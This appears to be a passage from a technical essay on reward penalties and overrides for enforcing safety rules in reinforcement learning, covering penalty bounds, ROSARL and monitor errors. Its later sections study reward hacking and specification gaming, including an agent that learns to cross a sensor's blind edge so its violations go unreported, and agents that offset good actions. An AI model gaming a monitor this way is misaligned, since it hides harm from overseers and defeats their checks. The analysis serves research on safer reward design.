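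The same mistake prevented learning in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grids. They rewarded agents for any reduction in the straight-line distance to the goal but did not penalize them for moving away again. None of the 20 runs learned the task, and the trained agents went in loops in almost every test episode. On the grid with the wall, agents trained with the same distance measure in potential-based form reached the goal 97% of the time.

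In a second well-known example, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017, *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. Random movements almost never produce a stack, so the researchers added smaller rewards for partial progress. In the published version, the arm earned 0.25 for raising the brick at least 3 cm above the table, which was supposed to require holding it. While the researchers were still designing these rewards, the agent learned to flip the brick over instead, which counted as a grasp because the reward calculation used the wrong reference point on the brick.

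In this example, which Krakovna and colleagues made famous, the agent received a fixed reward once the brick's bottom face was above 3 cm. Their description suggested that the reward grew with the face's height, but Krakovna corrected this in a comment on the article. Flipping the brick was an easy way to get that face high enough. Stacking it upside down on the other brick would have earned the same shaping reward but been harder.

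Flipping the brick may not have been the best policy, even under the faulty reward. In the published version, a finished stack earns 1.00, four times as much as a grasp. If the amounts were similar when the flipping occurred, the agent had settled for an easy reward and never discovered the larger one. Popov and colleagues also describe a failure closer to the bicycle's, in which an agent would not stack the brick because it would have stopped receiving the grasping reward before it started receiving the stacking reward.

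A potential-based version of the grasping reward would have removed the long-term gain from raising or flipping the brick, because the agent would later have lost whatever reward it got for doing so. Potential-based shaping protects a task from a designer's bad hints by cancelling them over the episode, but it also cancels shaping penalties meant to prohibit a behavior.

### Four rules on the delivery robot

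We can use the delivery robot to compare potential-based shaping with rules that penalise violations. As before, the short route returns 8 and the permitted route returns 4. In a second version of the task, the short route yields 20 extra points at step two, perhaps because a second parcel is just beyond the forbidden cell. The short route then returns 28, and the permitted route still returns 4.

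Potential-based shaping shifts the returns of both routes by the same amount, so the short route always has the higher return. With the potentials used earlier, the short route returns 3 in the first version and 23 in the second, and the permitted route returns −1 in both.

An additive penalty, p, has to be larger than the gap between the two routes, which is 4 points in the first version and 24 in the second. A penalty of 10 would make the robot obey the rule in the first version, but the robot would break the rule once someone left a second parcel behind the forbidden cell.

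A one-step override with ζ = 0 raises the short route's return from 8 to 9, because the penalty of 0 replaces the step cost of entering the cell. In the second version, it raises the return from 28 to 29.

**A permanent override** with ζ = 0 gives the short route a return of 0 in both versions, because the robot violates the rule on its first step and then receives none of the route's rewards.

| Rule | What it changes | Short route's return, without and with the extra 20 | Does it preserve the optimum? | Does the penalty needed depend on the task reward? |
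|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | Adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) at every step | 3 and 23 (permitted route: −1) | Yes, always | No potential is enough |
| Additive penalty | Subtracts p at the violating step | 8 − p and 28 − p | Only if p is too small to work | Yes: p must be above 4, or above 24 |
| One-step override | Replaces the reward at the violating step with ζ | 9 + ζ and 29 + ζ | Yes if ζ = 0 | Yes: ζ must be below −5, or below −25 |
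| Permanent override | Replaces the reward with ζ from the violation onwards | 2ζ in both cases | No if ζ = 0 | Not on what the robot would have earned after the violation |

The permanent override still depends partly on the task reward, because it makes the permitted route better than breaking the rule only if that route returns more than 2ζ. If the permitted route took 12 steps, it would return −2, and with ζ = 0 the robot would do better by breaking the rule.

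Rescaling the task rewards shows the same difference between the rules. An engineer might multiply every task reward by 10 to make training more stable. This leaves the optimal policy for the task unchanged, as Ng and colleagues note for positive rescaling in general. The short route now returns 80 and the permitted route 40. An additive penalty of 5, which was enough before, now leaves the short route at 75, still above the permitted route. Under a permanent override with ζ = 0, the short route still returns 0.

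### Writing an override as an added term

Replacing the reward r with ζ gives the same result as adding ζ − r to it, since r + (ζ − r) = ζ. An override could therefore be viewed as a kind of shaping reward.

An override can be written as a term added to the reward. For a permanent override with ζ = 0, the added terms on the short route are +1 and −9, which turn rewards of −1 and +9 into zeros. But this added term differs from an ordinary penalty, and from potential-based shaping, in ways that matter to a designer.

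First, the term depends on the task reward. When the short route yields 20 extra points, the term changes from −9 to −29 without anyone adjusting it. Designers who use a fixed additive penalty have to estimate how much reward a violation could bring, as De Giacomo and colleagues found with restraining bolts. An override cancels the task reward whether it is positive or negative, which is why a one-step override can leave the robot better off.

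Second, the term depends on history. If the robot may enter the cell after clearance, the term added to the same final move is −9 after a violation and 0 after a permitted entry. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that the optimal policies also stay the same when the potential depends on all the states the agent has visited so far, so history dependence alone would not put the override outside the theorem.

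The theorem does not cover the override because the override's added term is not a difference of potentials that returns to zero at the end of an episode. Such differences must have the same total on every route from the start to the destination, because the potentials of the states in between cancel. The override's added terms total −8 on the short route and 0 on the permitted route. Designers could reproduce these totals by giving the state "at the destination after a violation" a potential of −8, but this is a terminal state, and the guarantee requires its potential to be 0. Like the charging dock's 20 points, the −8 points would stay in the return, and they would make the permitted route optimal.

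Bahrpeyma mainly distinguishes between adding to the task reward and replacing it, and applies the invariance results directly only to added terms. A replacement may also preserve the optimal policy, but that requires a separate proof. The distinction helps classify methods, but it does not determine whether a rule can enforce a constraint, since an additive penalty can also change the optimal policy. Designers need a rule that is not potential-based to enforce a constraint that the optimal policy breaks. They can then choose between adding and replacing based on how well they know the task reward.

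### What researchers call shaping

Many researchers call any extra reward or penalty "reward shaping", whether or not it preserves the optimal policy. For example, *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2024) uses the term for a rule that replaces the reward with a constant, −C, whenever the agent's next state is unsafe. This rule is an override, so a reader who knows only that shaping preserves the optimal policy would wrongly conclude that the rule does too.

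Other papers distinguish shaping from reward changes that can alter the optimal policy. *ROSARL* (2023) contrasts shaping, which aims to speed up learning of the same optimal policy, with its own method, which chooses penalties for unsafe terminal states regardless of which policy was optimal before. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, prefers the term "reward augmentation" for a penalty that deliberately changes the optimal policy. This penalty is easy to confuse with potential-based shaping because it comes from an "artificial potential field", a standard tool in robotics, and uses the symbol Φ. But the penalty at each step is the value of Φ itself, not the difference between two values, so the penalties do not cancel.

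Hao trained a simulated robot arm to reach a target past two pillars whose size and exact position it couldn't observe. With a penalty only for collisions, the arm learned to pass within 9.6 mm of a pillar. Adding a penalty for coming within 80 mm of a pillar increased the smallest gap to 47.9 mm and made the arm's path about 19% longer. The wider gap helped when Hao increased the pillars' radius from 30 mm to 55 mm after training. Arms trained with the extra penalty still reached the target without a collision more than 88% of the time, compared with less than 10% for arms trained without it.

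A larger collision penalty was a poor substitute. Hao made it 25 to 50 times larger, but the arm learned to keep a safe distance in only one or two of ten training runs. A collision penalty is zero whether the arm is 1 mm or 50 mm from a pillar, so once the arm has learned not to touch the pillar, even a very large penalty gives it little reason to keep further away.

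## How large the penalty must be, and when violating still pays

An agent may do better by breaking the rule even when the monitor reports every violation at the step on which it happens and never raises a false alarm. This is because the override only sets the value of violating, and the value of obeying can be lower.

### The condition for compliance

Take a task that continues indefinitely, with a discount factor γ below 1 and a permanent override. An agent that breaks the rule now receives ζ at this step and at every later one, so its return is

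ζ + γζ + γ²ζ + … = ζ/(1 − γ).

Let V be the highest expected return the agent can get from its current state without ever breaking the rule. Obeying is better if

V > ζ/(1 − γ), which is the same as ζ < (1 − γ)V.

The quantity (1 − γ)V is a weighted average of the rewards along the best permitted course, with earlier rewards counting more. The penalty ζ must therefore be lower than the average reward the agent can get by obeying. If γ = 0.9 and the agent loses 0.5 points per step on the best permitted course, V is −5 and ζ must be below −0.5, so a penalty of 0 would leave the agent better off violating than obeying.

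V differs from state to state, and the condition has to hold in every state where the agent could break the rule. Otherwise the agent could obey for fifty steps, collecting the task reward each time, and then break the rule in a state where it expects little further reward from obeying. Designers who know the lowest possible task reward, r_min, can satisfy the condition everywhere by setting ζ below r_min, since no permitted course of action can average less than r_min.

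In a task that never ends, only the gap between ζ and the task rewards matters, so adding 2 to every task reward has the same effect on compliance as lowering ζ by 2. In a task with episodes, the extra 2 points per step would also give the agent a reason to prolong the episode. The weights in Adalat and Belardinelli's Island Navigation task may have this effect.

### Breaking the rule to stop losing

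Suppose the delivery robot's permitted route takes 14 steps, for a return of −13 + 9 = −4. The short route still returns 2ζ under a permanent override.

With ζ = 0, the short route returns 0, and the robot breaks the rule because a violation stops the losses. It gains nothing from the delivery, since the override cancels that reward too. The permitted route is better only if 2ζ is below −4, so ζ must be below −2.

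A penalty that works on one floor plan can fail on another. With ζ = −2.5, the short route through the forbidden cell returns −5, and the robot should take the permitted 14-step route. If someone closes a door and the permitted route grows to 20 steps, that route returns −10, and the best policy is again to go through the forbidden cell.

The penalty also has to be larger if a violation ends the episode, because it must outweigh all the later losses the agent avoids by ending early. The robot then receives ζ only once, and ζ must be below −4 instead of −2 to make the 14-step route better.

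*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) gives a mathematical example of a robot that can score higher by destroying itself. The robot loses 1 point per unit of time as it drives along a shelf, until it reaches the far end. If it drives off the near edge, it earns 1 point per unit of time while it falls, then breaks when it hits the ground. With no penalty for breaking, a robot at the near edge scores highest by driving off. Suppose it needs five units of time to cross the shelf and one to fall, and a reward one unit later counts about 37% as much. The paper's formula then requires a penalty of more than about 4.4 for hitting the ground, even though no reward in the example is larger than 1.

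### When the decision comes before the violation

A perfect monitor reports a violation when it happens, but the agent may have made it unavoidable much earlier. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call such a state irrecoverable and give the example of a car going too fast to stop before it reaches a pedestrian. Until the violation happens, the agent keeps collecting task rewards, and discounting shrinks the eventual penalty.

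Their penalty scheme is a permanent override. Once the agent enters an unsafe state, it stays there and receives −C at every step, whatever it does, so ζ = −C. They assume that the environment is deterministic, that all task rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and that a violation follows within a fixed number of steps once it has become unavoidable. Let H be the largest number of task rewards the agent can still collect after committing itself to a violation. The argument compares the best outcome of an unsafe action with the worst outcome of a safe one:

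1. After an unsafe action, the agent can receive at most r_max for H steps and then −C forever. That return is [r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ]/(1 − γ).
2. After a safe action, the agent can stay safe forever and receives at least r_min at every step. That return is r_min/(1 − γ).
3. The safe action is certain to be better if the first amount is below the second. Multiplying both by 1 − γ and solving for C gives

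C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

If the override begins with the very step that commits the agent, H is 0 and the bound becomes C > −r_min. This is the earlier rule that ζ must be below r_min. For larger H, the required penalty grows exponentially, at a speed that depends on γ. With task rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 1/γᴴ − 1:

| Task rewards still collected (H) | C must exceed, if γ = 0.99 | C must exceed, if γ = 0.9 |
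|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 1.87 |
| 50 | 0.65 | 193 |
| 100 | 1.73 | about 37,600 |

In their formal assumption, Thomas and colleagues count steps from the first irrecoverable state, which comes one step after the action that leads to it. Read strictly, the assumption raises the exponent by one, so the figure for H = 10 and γ = 0.99 becomes 0.12.

The required penalty can become impractically large when the delay is long and the agent is short-sighted, but a short delay hardly matters to a far-sighted agent. If the shelf robot's fall takes five units of time instead of one, the required penalty rises from 4.4 to about 295. Making the agent more far-sighted helps only up to a point, because it also gives more weight to the losses on the way to the far end. With a fall of one unit, lengthening the robot's discounting time from 0.2 units to 1 lowers the required penalty from about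 59 to 4.4, but lengthening it further to 10 raises the penalty to 5.4.

Delay also makes the bound for a permanent override depend on the whole range of task rewards, because the agent keeps whatever it collects before the override begins. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) adapts the argument to agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data. It computes a threshold from the highest and lowest rewards within the H steps before the violation, and applies it to the agent's estimates of return instead of to the rewards.

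Thomas and colleagues tested their method on four simulated robots. A one-legged hopper, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid had to move forward without falling over, and a running "cheetah" had to keep its head off the ground. The standard versions of the first three tasks give a bonus for every step the robot stays up. The researchers removed it so that the task reward would not already contain the safety rule. The agent learned to predict the results of its actions and practised on imagined sequences of 10 steps, so it could encounter some violations there first. The algorithm recalculated the penalty C during training from the highest and lowest rewards so far. Each violation ended the episode, but the algorithm valued the unsafe state at −C/(1 − γ), as if the agent had stayed there forever. With γ = 0.99, that value is −100C.

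Averaged over five runs per task, the method earned returns similar to or higher than those of several existing safety methods, with a fraction of their violations. When the researchers instead fixed C by hand, larger values led to substantially fewer violations, and reward grew more slowly.

These robots still committed violations during training. The theory allows this because it describes the optimal policy, not the agents produced during training. Thomas and colleagues also proved a version of the guarantee for agents with imperfect predictions, in which the agent always assumes the worst outcome possible under its model. In the experiments, they averaged over the predictions because assuming the worst made the agent too cautious to explore, so the guarantee doesn't cover the algorithm they ran.

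### When no route is free of risk

In a random environment, an agent may break the rule by accident, so the designers can only require it to make accidents as rare as possible. This can take a far larger penalty than deterring deliberate violations does.

Suppose the delivery robot's wheels sometimes slip. It can take a quick route along the edge of the forbidden cell, with a return of 6 and a 2% chance of slipping in, or a wide route with a return of 1 and a 1% chance. For simplicity, count any episode in which it slips in as worth ζ in total. The expected returns are:

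- Quick route: 0.98 × 6 + 0.02ζ = 5.88 + 0.02ζ
- Wide route: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01ζ = 0.99 + 0.01ζ

The wide route is better only if the penalty ζ is below −489. The two routes differ by only 5 points, but the wide route lowers the risk of the penalty by just one percentage point, so the penalty must be about a hundred times as large as the 5-point difference.

In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension of their bound to random environments. They compare a safe action, whose risk of ever causing a violation can be kept below p, with an unsafe one that causes a violation within H steps with probability at least q. One condition on the penalty C involves dividing by qγᴴ − p, so it yields a usable penalty only if q is sufficiently far above p. They also remark that q cannot exceed p, in which case the divisor is negative and, with positive task rewards, no penalty meets the condition.

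*ROSARL*, which chooses penalties for unsafe terminal states, makes this gap part of its formula. Its authors ask for a single reward at unsafe states that makes the optimal policy as safe as the environment allows, whatever the task. They call it the Minmax penalty. The 2023 version of the paper gave it as

min{R_MIN, (R_MIN − R_MAX) × D/C},

where R_MIN and R_MAX are the lowest and highest task rewards. Here C is no longer Thomas and colleagues' penalty:

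- D, the diameter, is the longest expected time to the end of an episode, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to reach an end.
- C, the controllability, is the smallest non-zero difference that a choice of policy can make to the probability of ending in an unsafe state. If nothing in the environment is random, C is 1.

Two policies' task returns can differ by at most (R_MAX − R_MIN) × D. Dividing by C accounts for the smallest difference in risk that the penalty may have to act on, as with the slipping robot. The penalty replaces the task reward when the agent enters an unsafe state, so it is an override, but it lasts only one step because the episode then ends.

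The formula needs a range of rewards that includes 0. If every step of a task gives a reward of −1, R_MIN and R_MAX are both −1 and the formula gives −1. An agent facing a 14-step permitted route would then prefer a one-step violation with a return of −1.5 to a return of −14. Setting R_MAX to 0 makes the formula give −14, and any penalty below −14 is enough. As before, the agent violates to escape further losses, because short episodes have the highest returns when all rewards are negative.

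### From an exact threshold to an estimate

According to the 2023 theorem, the optimal policy is safe for every task reward if the penalty is below the formula's value, and unsafe for every task reward if the penalty is above it. The second claim would make the formula an exact threshold.

The delivery robot is a counterexample to the second part. Suppose entering the forbidden cell ends the episode and the wheels never slip. On a floor with 20 cells, a fixed policy that reaches an end takes at most 19 steps. Task rewards run from −1 to 9, so the formula gives a penalty of −10 × 19 = −190. But the original six-step permitted route returns 4, so a penalty of −10 is already enough to make obeying better. The formula's penalty is large enough for the worst task reward within the range, and most tasks need much less.

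The 2024 revision of *ROSARL* drops the exact threshold. It defines the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty that makes optimal policies safe whatever the task rewards, and uses diameter and controllability only to bound it from below and above. It also proves that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every large environment.

The practical algorithm in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) does not need D or C. The agent tracks the lowest and highest values it has estimated for any state, and uses the lowest minus the highest as the penalty for unsafe transitions. On the delivery robot's 14-step route, the values run from −4 at the start to 9 just before delivery, so the penalty would be −13, which is low enough even if a violation ends the episode. The method adds no settings to tune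 and works with any reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates values.

Small differences in risk probably remain a problem for this rule, since it does not divide by anything like C. The slipping robot needs a penalty below −489, but the estimated values on its two routes differ by less than 10 points before any penalty. Poor estimates early in training might push the penalty lower, but the rule does not ensure that it falls far enough.

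In *ROSARL*, the researchers computed optimal policies for a range of penalties in a chain-walk, a minimal environment where the agent moves along a chain of states. Small penalties gave policies that often ended in the unsafe state, and large ones took longer to learn. They found the same pattern in a gridworld with lava when they varied the penalty from 0 to −5. The penalty that the agent learned for itself balanced failures against training time well.

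The researchers then made the agent's moves less reliable, raising the chance of a slip from 0 to 0.5. With no slipping, a fairly small penalty was enough to make the agent avoid the lava consistently. As slips became more common, the algorithm settled on larger penalties, and the agent learned a longer route further from the lava. Failures still became more frequent, because the agent started next to the lava and could slip in before it got away.

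The researchers used a harder variant of a task in Safety Gym, a simulator in which a robot has to reach a goal among hazards. In this variant, the episode ends when the robot touches a hazard. A run failed if the robot touched a hazard or took more than 1,000 steps. Standard constrained algorithms earned high returns but still failed often, even with their limit on safety violations set to 0. The learned penalty greatly reduced failures but also lowered returns, partly because the task rewards moving straight towards the goal.

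The original version of the task is less favourable to the method, because every episode lasts 1,000 steps and touching a hazard does not end it. In this version, the algorithm replaced the reward at each step the robot spent in a hazard. The robot was still safer than those trained with the constrained algorithms, but it struggled to earn reward while avoiding the hazards. The theorem does not apply here because it assumes that unsafe states are terminal.

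### Larger penalties are harmless only in theory

When the right penalty is hard to calculate, designers might simply choose an enormous one. Massiani and colleagues prove that this does no harm to the optimal policy if the environment is deterministic and there is a limit on how long failure can take once it has become unavoidable. Under these conditions, there is a finite penalty, p*, above which every optimal policy avoids failure wherever it can be avoided and earns as much as any policy that never fails.

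The reason is that a safe policy never incurs the penalty. Once p is above p*, the best policy avoids failure from every state where it can, and raising p further doesn't change the value of those states. It only lowers the value of states where failure is unavoidable. Their main theorem covers failures that end the task, with the penalty subtracted once. They note that it extends to tasks that continue after a failure, provided the penalty also outweighs any reward the agent could still collect.

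How large p* has to be depends heavily on how the designers write the task reward. Massiani and colleagues show this with a simplified satellite that has to stay between a minimum and a maximum distance from a planet, with a discount factor of 0.6:

- If the only reward is 1 point for resting at the target position, any penalty above 0 is enough, because no doomed state earns anything.
- If the satellite earns 1 point whenever it is near the target distance, whatever its speed, the penalty has to be 111. A satellite that is moving too fast to be saved can still collect rewards on its way past.
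- If the satellite instead loses points for high speed and for using its thruster, the penalty has to be 136. Some states from which it could be saved are then worth less than states in which it is lost.

In this example, rewarding an agent in doomed states, or subtracting reward for the work of staying safe, therefore raises the penalty needed to enforce the rule by a factor of about 100. Designers can often change the task reward more easily than they can calculate p*.

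The theorem is compatible with the slower learning in the lava gridworld and in Thomas and colleagues' experiments, because it concerns which policy is best, not how long training takes to find it. An agent still acting partly at random will sometimes hit the hazard, and a huge penalty can teach it to avoid the whole area, including the safe path. Massiani and colleagues expect very large penalties to cause poor exploration and numerical problems in practice, and they recommend the smallest penalty that is large enough. They consider it an open question whether any finite penalty guarantees safety when a neural network estimates the values. A network's estimates for safe and doomed states are linked, so a penalty meant for the doomed states can also distort its estimates for the safe ones.

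Researchers often choose the penalty by trying widely separated values. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained comparison agents with additive penalties of 1 and 1,000 per unsafe step. The quadrotor agents started from a policy that could already follow the required path, so that poor early exploration would not make the comparison unfair.

The theorem can fail when outcomes are random. Suppose the slipping robot can also stand still at no risk until the episode ends after 100 steps, for a return of −100. At ζ = −1,000, the wide route returns about −9 and is the best choice. Once ζ falls below about −10,100, the expected penalty from the 1% risk of failure makes standing still better, and the robot no longer delivers anything. Massiani and colleagues expect their results to carry over to random environments where an agent can still rule out failure completely,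 but they expect penalties to harm performance where it cannot.

### After the first violation

Under a permanent override, a further violation does not lower the reward at any step, as the merchant's second dangerous area illustrated. No choice of ζ removes this drawback. If the task has no end, the reward also gives the agent no reason to do the task.

In an episodic task, once a negative ζ replaces the reward, the agent's return depends only on how soon the episode ends. Suppose the delivery robot has slipped into the forbidden cell and now receives −3 per step. It can reach the destination in two steps through a second forbidden cell, for a return of −6, or in six steps around it, for a return of −18. The override therefore gives the robot a reason to break the rule again.

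This matters most after accidents. A robot that violates the rule through no fault of its policy learns nothing about careful behaviour from the rest of that episode. Because the agent can observe that the automaton is in its *Violated* state, it can also learn to act differently there. Training therefore gives the robot no reason to be careful after a first mistake, even though people near it will still need it to be careful once it is in use.

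Ending the episode at the first violation, as in Thomas and colleagues' work and the main *ROSARL* experiments, avoids rewarding bad behaviour afterwards. But it leaves the agent with no experience of what to do after a violation. Designers could instead lower ζ with each further violation. For the robot in the example, the penalty after a second violation would have to be below −9 per step, so that the robot loses more in two steps than the 18 points it would lose by taking the detour. Designers would then have to repeat the calculation for a third violation, making the override less simple. The alternative is to add a separate penalty for each violation, as in Neufeld and colleagues' restraining bolts.

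### The penalty as a price

An agent that maximises return adds the penalty to its other rewards, so it breaks the rule whenever doing so gains more than the penalty takes away. With ζ = −100, the slipping robot's quick route returns 3.88 and its wide route −0.01, so the best policy accepts twice the risk of entering the forbidden cell to deliver faster. The penalty has not technically failed, because the designers chose its size, and at that size the quick route has the higher return.

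For some rules, designers want the agent to commit a violation when the benefit outweighs the penalty. A delivery company may be happy for its robot to use more electricity if the parcel arrives sooner, and a penalty per unit of electricity tells the robot when that is worthwhile. *ROSARL* suggests scaling the penalty to the seriousness of the harm, since breaking a vase is less bad than hitting a baby. With smaller penalties, the agent would pass closer to hazards, and with the largest it would take the safest route. If the agent should never break a rule, the penalty has to be high enough that violating it is never worthwhile. The agent responds to the expected penalty, which is discounted for delay and for the chance of a violation, and a monitor that misses some violations lowers it further.

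A penalty is also a poor way to set a limit on risk. In an example from Massiani and colleagues, an agent chooses how often to take a rewarding action that leads to failure. The designers accept a small risk, and the best policy within their limit takes the action 10% of the time. The optimal policy always takes the action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every frequency gives the same return, so the policy that respects the limit gets no higher return than one that fails every time.

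## When the verdict and the intended constraint come apart

The calculations of how low to set ζ assumed that the monitor reports every violation. Real monitors miss some violations, and those keep their full task reward, so training teaches the agent only to avoid the verdict "violated".

### A harsher penalty on three routes

Suppose again that the floor sensor in the delivery robot's forbidden cell does not cover one edge. The robot can go straight through the cell in two steps, cross it along the uncovered edge in three, or take the permitted route in six. A permanent override starts as soon as the sensor detects the robot, which happens at step one on the straight route.

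| Route | Breaks the constraint | Verdict | Return with no monitor | Return if ζ = 0 | Return if ζ = −10 | Return if ζ = −1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through | Yes | Violated | 8 | 0 | −20 | −2,000 |
| Along the edge | Yes | Not violated | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Permitted | No | Not violated | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The best policy goes straight through the cell when there is no monitor, and crosses along the edge when there is one, whatever the value of ζ. A harsher penalty lowers the return only on the route the monitor flags, so it cannot make avoiding the cell the best policy. The designers would see reported violations fall to zero while the robot still entered the cell on every delivery.

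A larger penalty helps if the sensor misses violations at random. If it detects 10% of edge crossings, always at step one, the expected return from crossing there is 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 3ζ, and the permitted route is better once ζ is below about −7.7. If it detects 1% of them, ζ must be below about −98.

False alarms can cancel this benefit. Suppose the sensor detects 1% of edge crossings but also raises a false alarm at the start of 5% of permitted trips. The edge route then returns 6.93 + 0.03ζ on average, and the permitted route returns 3.8 + 0.3ζ. Each extra point of penalty lowers the average return of the permitted route ten times as much as that of the edge route, so no negative ζ makes the permitted route better.

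Training can also make an earlier test of the monitor misleading. Suppose an untrained robot enters the cell 1,000 times, including 10 times along the edge. The monitor misses those 10 entries and catches the other 990, so its detection rate is 99%. After training, the robot enters only along the edge, and the detection rate falls to zero even though the monitor hasn't changed.

### Proxy reward and true reward

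Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a general definition that covers this case. They distinguish the true reward, which reflects what the designers want, from the proxy reward, which the agent is trained on. The two are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

where J is the expected return. Moving from π to π′ then looks like an improvement under the proxy but is a change for the worse.

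For the delivery robot, the proxy is the reward after any override. If the designers consider a delivery through the forbidden cell to be worth −20, the proxy and the true reward form a hackable pair, because switching from the permitted route to the edge route raises the proxy return from 4 to 7 but lowers the true return from 4 to −20.

A proxy can leave something out without being hackable. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot chooses which of three equally important rooms to clean. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another under the proxy but lower under the true reward. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher under the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, but lower under the true reward.

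These policies involve no randomness. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent can use any random policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. Suppose three routes have true returns of 10, 5 and 0 and proxy returns of 10, 8 and 0. Both rewards rank the routes in the same order. But a policy that takes the best route 60% of the time and the worst route 40% of the time has an expected return of 6 under both, which is better than the middle route under the true reward and worse under the proxy. Considering only policies close to optimal under the proxy does not avoid the problem.

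By this standard, even a monitor that catches every violation will usually produce a hackable reward, because to prevent this the penalty would have to match exactly how bad the designers think a violation is. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy doesn't always lead to hacking. They cite an earlier study in which optimising hand-made proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings.

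*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition "clearly too restrictive" and argues for a threshold on the true reward instead. Its own definition, as restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), requires the proxy to be correlated with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if its optimal policy has a lower true return than the reference policy.

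The answer then depends on the reference policy. If we ignore the correlation requirement, the robot's edge crossing counts as hacking when the reference is the permitted route, because −20 is below 4. It does not count when the reference is the unmonitored robot, which already drove through the cell, because the monitor has neither improved nor worsened that robot's behaviour.

### Specification gaming or measurement error

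An undetected edge crossing is a measurement error, since the robot was in the cell and the sensor did not register it. Whether it is also specification gaming, as Krakovna and colleagues define it, depends on what the rule refers to. If the rule is about the robot's real position, the robot has violated it and the monitor has made a mistake. If the rule is about the sensor's reading, the robot has satisfied it literally without doing what the designers wanted, which is specification gaming. Only the sensor's reading affects the reward, so training pushes the robot towards satisfying the rule about the reading.

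The definition applies whatever caused the behaviour, but designers need to know the cause. If a robot crosses the uncovered edge as often as it would have without the monitor, the crossings show only that the sensor is incomplete. But if it crosses there more often because those crossings kept their reward, it has learned to exploit the gap. To distinguish these cases, designers could train one group of robots with the override and another without it, then compare how often each group crosses there.

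The monitor's verdict can differ from the intended constraint because the labels are wrong, the formula allows behaviour that the designers did not intend, the rewards fail to encode the formula, or the agent interferes with the sensor.

### Labels that miss the harm

An automaton's state depends on past events, so one wrong label can affect many later verdicts. Suppose the robot must stay out of the cell until a person has cleared it. One false reading of *clear* moves the automaton permanently to *Cleared*, and the monitor then treats every later entry as permitted. A false reading of *cell* before clearance instead moves the automaton to *Violated*, and the robot receives ζ for the rest of the episode.

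Much of the research on noisy labels concerns reward machines, automata that issue rewards as they change state. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) warns that an agent's estimate of the machine's state can quickly diverge from reality. In its example, an agent has to mine gold and take it to a depot. If the agent mistakes a less valuable mineral for gold, it may go to the depot too early and fail the task.

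*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns the reward machine from noisy labels. The agent uses the sensor's output to estimate how likely each event is to have occurred, and keeps a probability for each state of the machine. Across a range of noise levels, it performed about as well as agents with hand-written machines and better than agents that used a recurrent neural network for memory.

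This success does not show that an override would be safe with a noisy sensor. In these tasks, the environment rewards the agent for actually completing the task, so a labelling error only makes the task harder. Under an override, the same error can increase the agent's reward, and training then favours situations where the error occurs.

### Formulas satisfied without doing what they were written for

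If a rule forbids a merchant from taking wood where there are trees, a merchant who stays away from trees satisfies it only because its condition never arises. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. A robot trained with the rule "whenever a person signals, wait at the next step" could learn to avoid people, since an episode without signals carries no risk of a penalty. Avoiding people may be welcome in a warehouse, but not if the robot is supposed to collect parcels from them.

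*Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* demonstrates the problem on FrozenLake, a standard grid task in which an agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. The specification adds a third clause:

F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset),

where → means "if … then". If the agent ever visits a cell labelled *act*, it must later visit one labelled *reset*. One path to the goal visits both cells and another visits neither. Both take eight moves, satisfy the formula and earn the same task reward.

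The paper tests whether a clause mattered by making the required response impossible. If *reset* can never occur, the third clause becomes G ¬act, "never visit *act*". The path that avoids *act* still satisfies the formula, so its success didn't depend on the reset requirement. The other path now fails because it relied on the reset. The vacuity score is the share of a policy's successful episodes in which the clause played no part. A policy that avoids *act* in three of every four successful episodes scores 0.75.

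A high score might mean that the environment left the agent no choice. The paper therefore also calculates the lowest score that any sufficiently successful policy could have. In FrozenLake, a successful policy can score zero by taking the path through *act* and *reset*, so an agent that always avoids *act* was not forced to do so.

Removing the clause and retraining can mislead, because both paths are perfect solutions with or without the clause. A difference between the two trained agents may reflect only how the learning algorithm broke a tie. The paper proves that this can happen under standard rewards for satisfying a formula, and finds related problems in a collection of 173 published specifications.

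### Offsetting

In an older example, agents reduced a penalty by undoing the good they had done. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied penalties for unwanted side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way to a goal. Their agents received

task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state),

where d measures how far the world has moved from a baseline and β sets the strength of the penalty. One natural baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start of the episode.

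The test environment is much like Conveyor Belt, and the agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off, collected the 50 points and then put it back on the belt, where it broke. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

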